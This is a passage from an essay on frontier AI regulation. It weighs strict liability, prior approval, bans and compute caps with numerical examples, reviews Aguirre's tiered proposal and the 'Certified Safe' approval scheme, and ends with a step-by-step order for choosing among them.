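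The lower minimum also makes sense only if liability is strong enough. If victims won less than about 23% of the time, the regulator would do better to require $9m from everyone. Liability for a catastrophe may well be that weak, since the developer in the training example can pay only a fifth of the harm. A government should therefore be cautious about relaxing safety rules for frontier AI on the grounds that companies can be sued.

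Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion about negligence. When companies cannot predict what courts will require, some take too little care, as Calfee and Craswell had shown. A minimum standard can correct this, but it should be set below the ideal level of care because the threat of lawsuits already provides part of the incentive.

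In the earlier example of a vague negligence rule, a regulator could require the worthwhile safeguard that the developer refused to buy. But a minimum standard does not stop companies from buying conspicuous precautions that cost more than they are worth.

Liability and approval can also screen training runs together. Suppose half of all proposed runs are dangerous. In the earlier examples, liability gained society $0.5bn per proposed run if developers could pay damages in full but mistook 40% of dangerous runs for safe ones. A $1bn test that misjudged 20% of safe runs and 20% of dangerous ones gained nothing. Combining the two raises the gain to $0.9bn, because developers abandon most dangerous runs before anyone pays to test them, and the test catches most of the rest.

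This assumes that the developer and the regulator make their mistakes independently. If the developer has also misjudged every dangerous run that passes the test, the gain falls to $0.3bn, less than liability achieves alone. A regulator that only reviews the developer's tests is likely to repeat the developer's mistakes.

### Should approval protect a company from lawsuits?

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue for protecting companies from some or all liability if a regulator has checked in advance that they meet its safety standards. Courts sometimes punish careful companies by mistake. The protection can reduce companies' fear of this, which can stop them from doing things that would benefit society much more than the companies themselves.

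Suppose a run has a 1% risk of an accident and is worth $10bn to society but only $3bn to its developer, which has taken every reasonable precaution. If courts applied negligence correctly, the developer would owe nothing and go ahead, and society would gain $5bn after subtracting $5bn in expected harm. If courts wrongly blamed careful developers after 70% of accidents, the developer would expect to pay $3.5bn and, without a liability shield, would abandon the run.

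The objection is that a company shielded from liability has less reason to keep improving safety. Suppose that after approval, the developer's engineers find a $100m repair that would cut the risk from 1% to 0.8% and reduce the expected harm to other people by $1bn. A strictly liable developer would make the repair even if it could pay only $100bn in damages, because it would save $200m in expected damages, whereas a shielded developer would save nothing.

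American law is divided on whether regulatory approval should protect companies from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state lawsuits over its safety, but in 2009 it ruled that federal approval of a drug's label does not by itself give the manufacturer similar protection. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also accept that compliance should sometimes reduce penalties without removing them. For frontier AI, partial protection seems wiser, because developers will learn much about a model only after its approval. They should at least remain liable for dangers they hid from the regulator or discovered later and ignored.

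### Comparing the regimes

The table brings together society's average gains and losses, in billions of dollars, for a training run worth $10bn that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 4% risk.

| Regime | 1% run | 4% run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | +5 | −10 | −2.5 |
| Strict liability, if the developer knows the risk and can pay in full | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Strict liability, if the developer can pay only $100bn | +5 | −10 | −2.5 |
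| Ban that everyone obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval after a perfect test costing $1bn | +4 | −1 | +1.5 |

Strict liability is the best option if the developer can pay for the harm it causes, but ties for worst if it cannot, so a government should check the developer's finances before choosing liability. Prior approval never does as well as perfect liability, but it still works if the developer cannot pay.

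The ranking also depends on how many runs are safe. With a perfect test, approval gains $5bn from each safe run but costs $1bn for every run, so a ban is better when fewer than one run in five is safe. When more than nine in ten are safe, testing costs more than it saves, so having no rule is better than requiring approval.

A regulator that does not know the proportion at the start can learn it from the tests. It can also make developers pay for the tests, since a developer that knows its run is dangerous will not spend $1bn on a test it expects to fail. If every developer knew its own risk, only the safe half would apply, and the average gain from approval would rise from $1.5bn to $2bn.

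### Aguirre's tiers

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes using all three instruments. He argues that AI is most dangerous when it acts on its own, handles many kinds of task, and matches human experts at them.

Developers could train a system strong in only one of these properties without permission. They would have to register a system strong in two, and obtain approval before releasing it. A system strong in all three would need approval before both training and release. Aguirre would forbid training or using any system that exceeds 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 operations a second when running, until countries agreed to lift the limit. His training limit is a hundred times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders bill.

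| Part of the design | Failure of penalties that it addresses | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability shared by all the companies responsible | Victims cannot prove fault, or one company cannot pay alone | Harm greater than all of them can pay |
| Personal liability for executives, including prison in the worst cases | The company has too little to lose | Executives who honestly underestimate the risk |
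| Safe harbours, which restore ordinary negligence rules for safer systems | Developers gain too little from choosing a safer design | Dangerous systems that qualify |
| Court orders to stop | Damages come too late | Runs that outsiders do not know about |
| Prior approval | The developer misjudges the risk or cannot pay | Systems that turn out more capable than the developer predicted |
| Computing limit | Fines do not deter hidden runs or stop a race | Dangerous systems below the limit |

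Shared liability could deter a risky training run. If a cloud company with $200bn were also liable for the run with a 4% chance of disaster, victims could collect $300bn. The expected bill would be $12bn, more than the run is worth, so the two companies together would have no financial reason to go ahead.

The safe harbours give developers only a limited incentive to improve safety, because a developer will not spend more to qualify than it would otherwise expect to pay in liability. A developer with only $100bn and no partners expects to pay $4bn in liability for the run with a 4% chance of disaster, so it would spend at most $4bn on making the system safer.

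One of the safe harbours depends only on computing power. It would cover models trained with less than a set limit, which would be at most a tenth of the cap and so could be as high as 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of that. As training becomes more efficient, a system with all three dangerous properties could be trained below the limit and qualify. Aguirre expects governments to lower the cap as methods improve, but they would have to lower the safe harbour's limit too.

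Aguirre does not think liability can ultimately prevent large-scale harm. He wants it early because legislators can clarify it without writing detailed standards, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Once regulation is in place, complying with it would become the safe harbour from liability. Putting liability first makes sense, but until approval begins, little except the computing limit would restrain a developer that cannot pay damages.

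### The approval scheme in "Certified Safe"

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) relies mainly on prior approval, adapting the process American regulators use to certify aircraft. The scheme would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training, the developer would have to describe the model, predict its abilities at several points during training, and show that its safeguards and security were adequate. Requiring approval at this stage allows regulators to stop unsafe projects by developers that could not pay for the damage an accident would cause. It also helps protect newly trained models from theft, which could happen before a review at release.

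During training, the developer would compare the model's abilities with the predictions, and the regulator could pause the run if the two differed too much. This would guard against overconfidence, because a developer that cannot predict what its model will be able to do probably cannot predict how dangerous it will be. But like any approval in stages, it helps only if the warning comes before the accident.

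While training continued, the regulator and the developer would agree on the requirements for release and how to test whether the model meets them. To catch false reports, the regulator would have full access to the finished model, repeat some of the tests and add secret ones of its own. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and finally admitted it after an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators. Salvador therefore recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers.

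After release, the regulator would continue inspections and could fine the developer or withdraw its approval. A company that expects to need approval for its next model also has a reason to behave well now, even if it has little money. That incentive is weakest when one model looks more valuable than everything that might follow. A developer in that position might secretly use an unapproved model internally, which Salvador considers one of the hardest problems to solve.

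The scheme has other gaps. Nobody yet knows how to write a list of requirements that would cover every serious danger, or how to prove that a model meets each one. The computing threshold would also become outdated, like the one in the Sanders bill. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by the threshold would fall from over $150m in 2024 to $1m by 2028. An American approval system also wouldn't cover dangerous training runs in other countries, whereas Aguirre proposes an international agreement.

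Salvador treats liability as a supplement, partly because victims would find negligence hard to prove. Companies that followed ordinary industry practice would also usually avoid liability for negligence, so they would have little reason to invent better safeguards. Strict liability would remove both problems. Aguirre's version would work well as an addition to this scheme because it would give developers a reason to fix faults that the regulator had missed.

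Either design would need a new law in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to accept prior approval for AI models, even if some of the software is constitutionally protected speech. But they think Congress would have to authorize it, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such broad powers under existing laws. That is a problem for Aguirre's plan, which would start licensing by executive order or through an existing agency. Mark and Scher also warn that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI, so Congress would need to let the regulator change its tests and thresholds quickly.

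### An order for choosing

A government could take the decisions in this order.

1. Find out whether those responsible could pay for the worst accident and whether they judge its risk correctly. If so, strict liability is enough. If that was a mistake, companies will move risky work into subsidiaries with few assets, insurers will estimate much higher risks than developers do, or an accident will leave victims unpaid.

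2. If liability is not enough, look for a test that can separate safe runs from dangerous ones before they do harm. Require approval if the safe runs are worth more than the cost of testing all of them. If the test is too weak, approved models will cause accidents or near misses that it should have predicted. If it is too strict, later research will clear many of the runs it blocked.

3. If no such test exists and the average run does more harm than good, forbid the runs and pay for research into a test. Make the ban permanent only if safe runs are very rare or the research is unlikely to succeed. A temporary ban is failing if its end date approaches and nobody knows more about the risk. A permanent one was a mistake if somebody finds a cheap test that many of the forbidden runs would pass.

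4. Before relying on a ban or an approval rule, check that the expected sanction exceeds what a developer could gain by breaking it, including what it would gain by beating a rival. If it does not, pay for more inspections or control the supply of chips, because a larger fine may be impossible to collect. Enforcement is too weak if violations come to light through leaks and accidents instead of inspections, or if companies pay their fines and carry on.

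5. Keep developers liable after approval, and shield them only as far as courts wrongly punish careful companies. If the shield is too broad, developers will stop repairing faults once they have permission. If it is too narrow, they will abandon runs that have passed the test and that society would want to go ahead.
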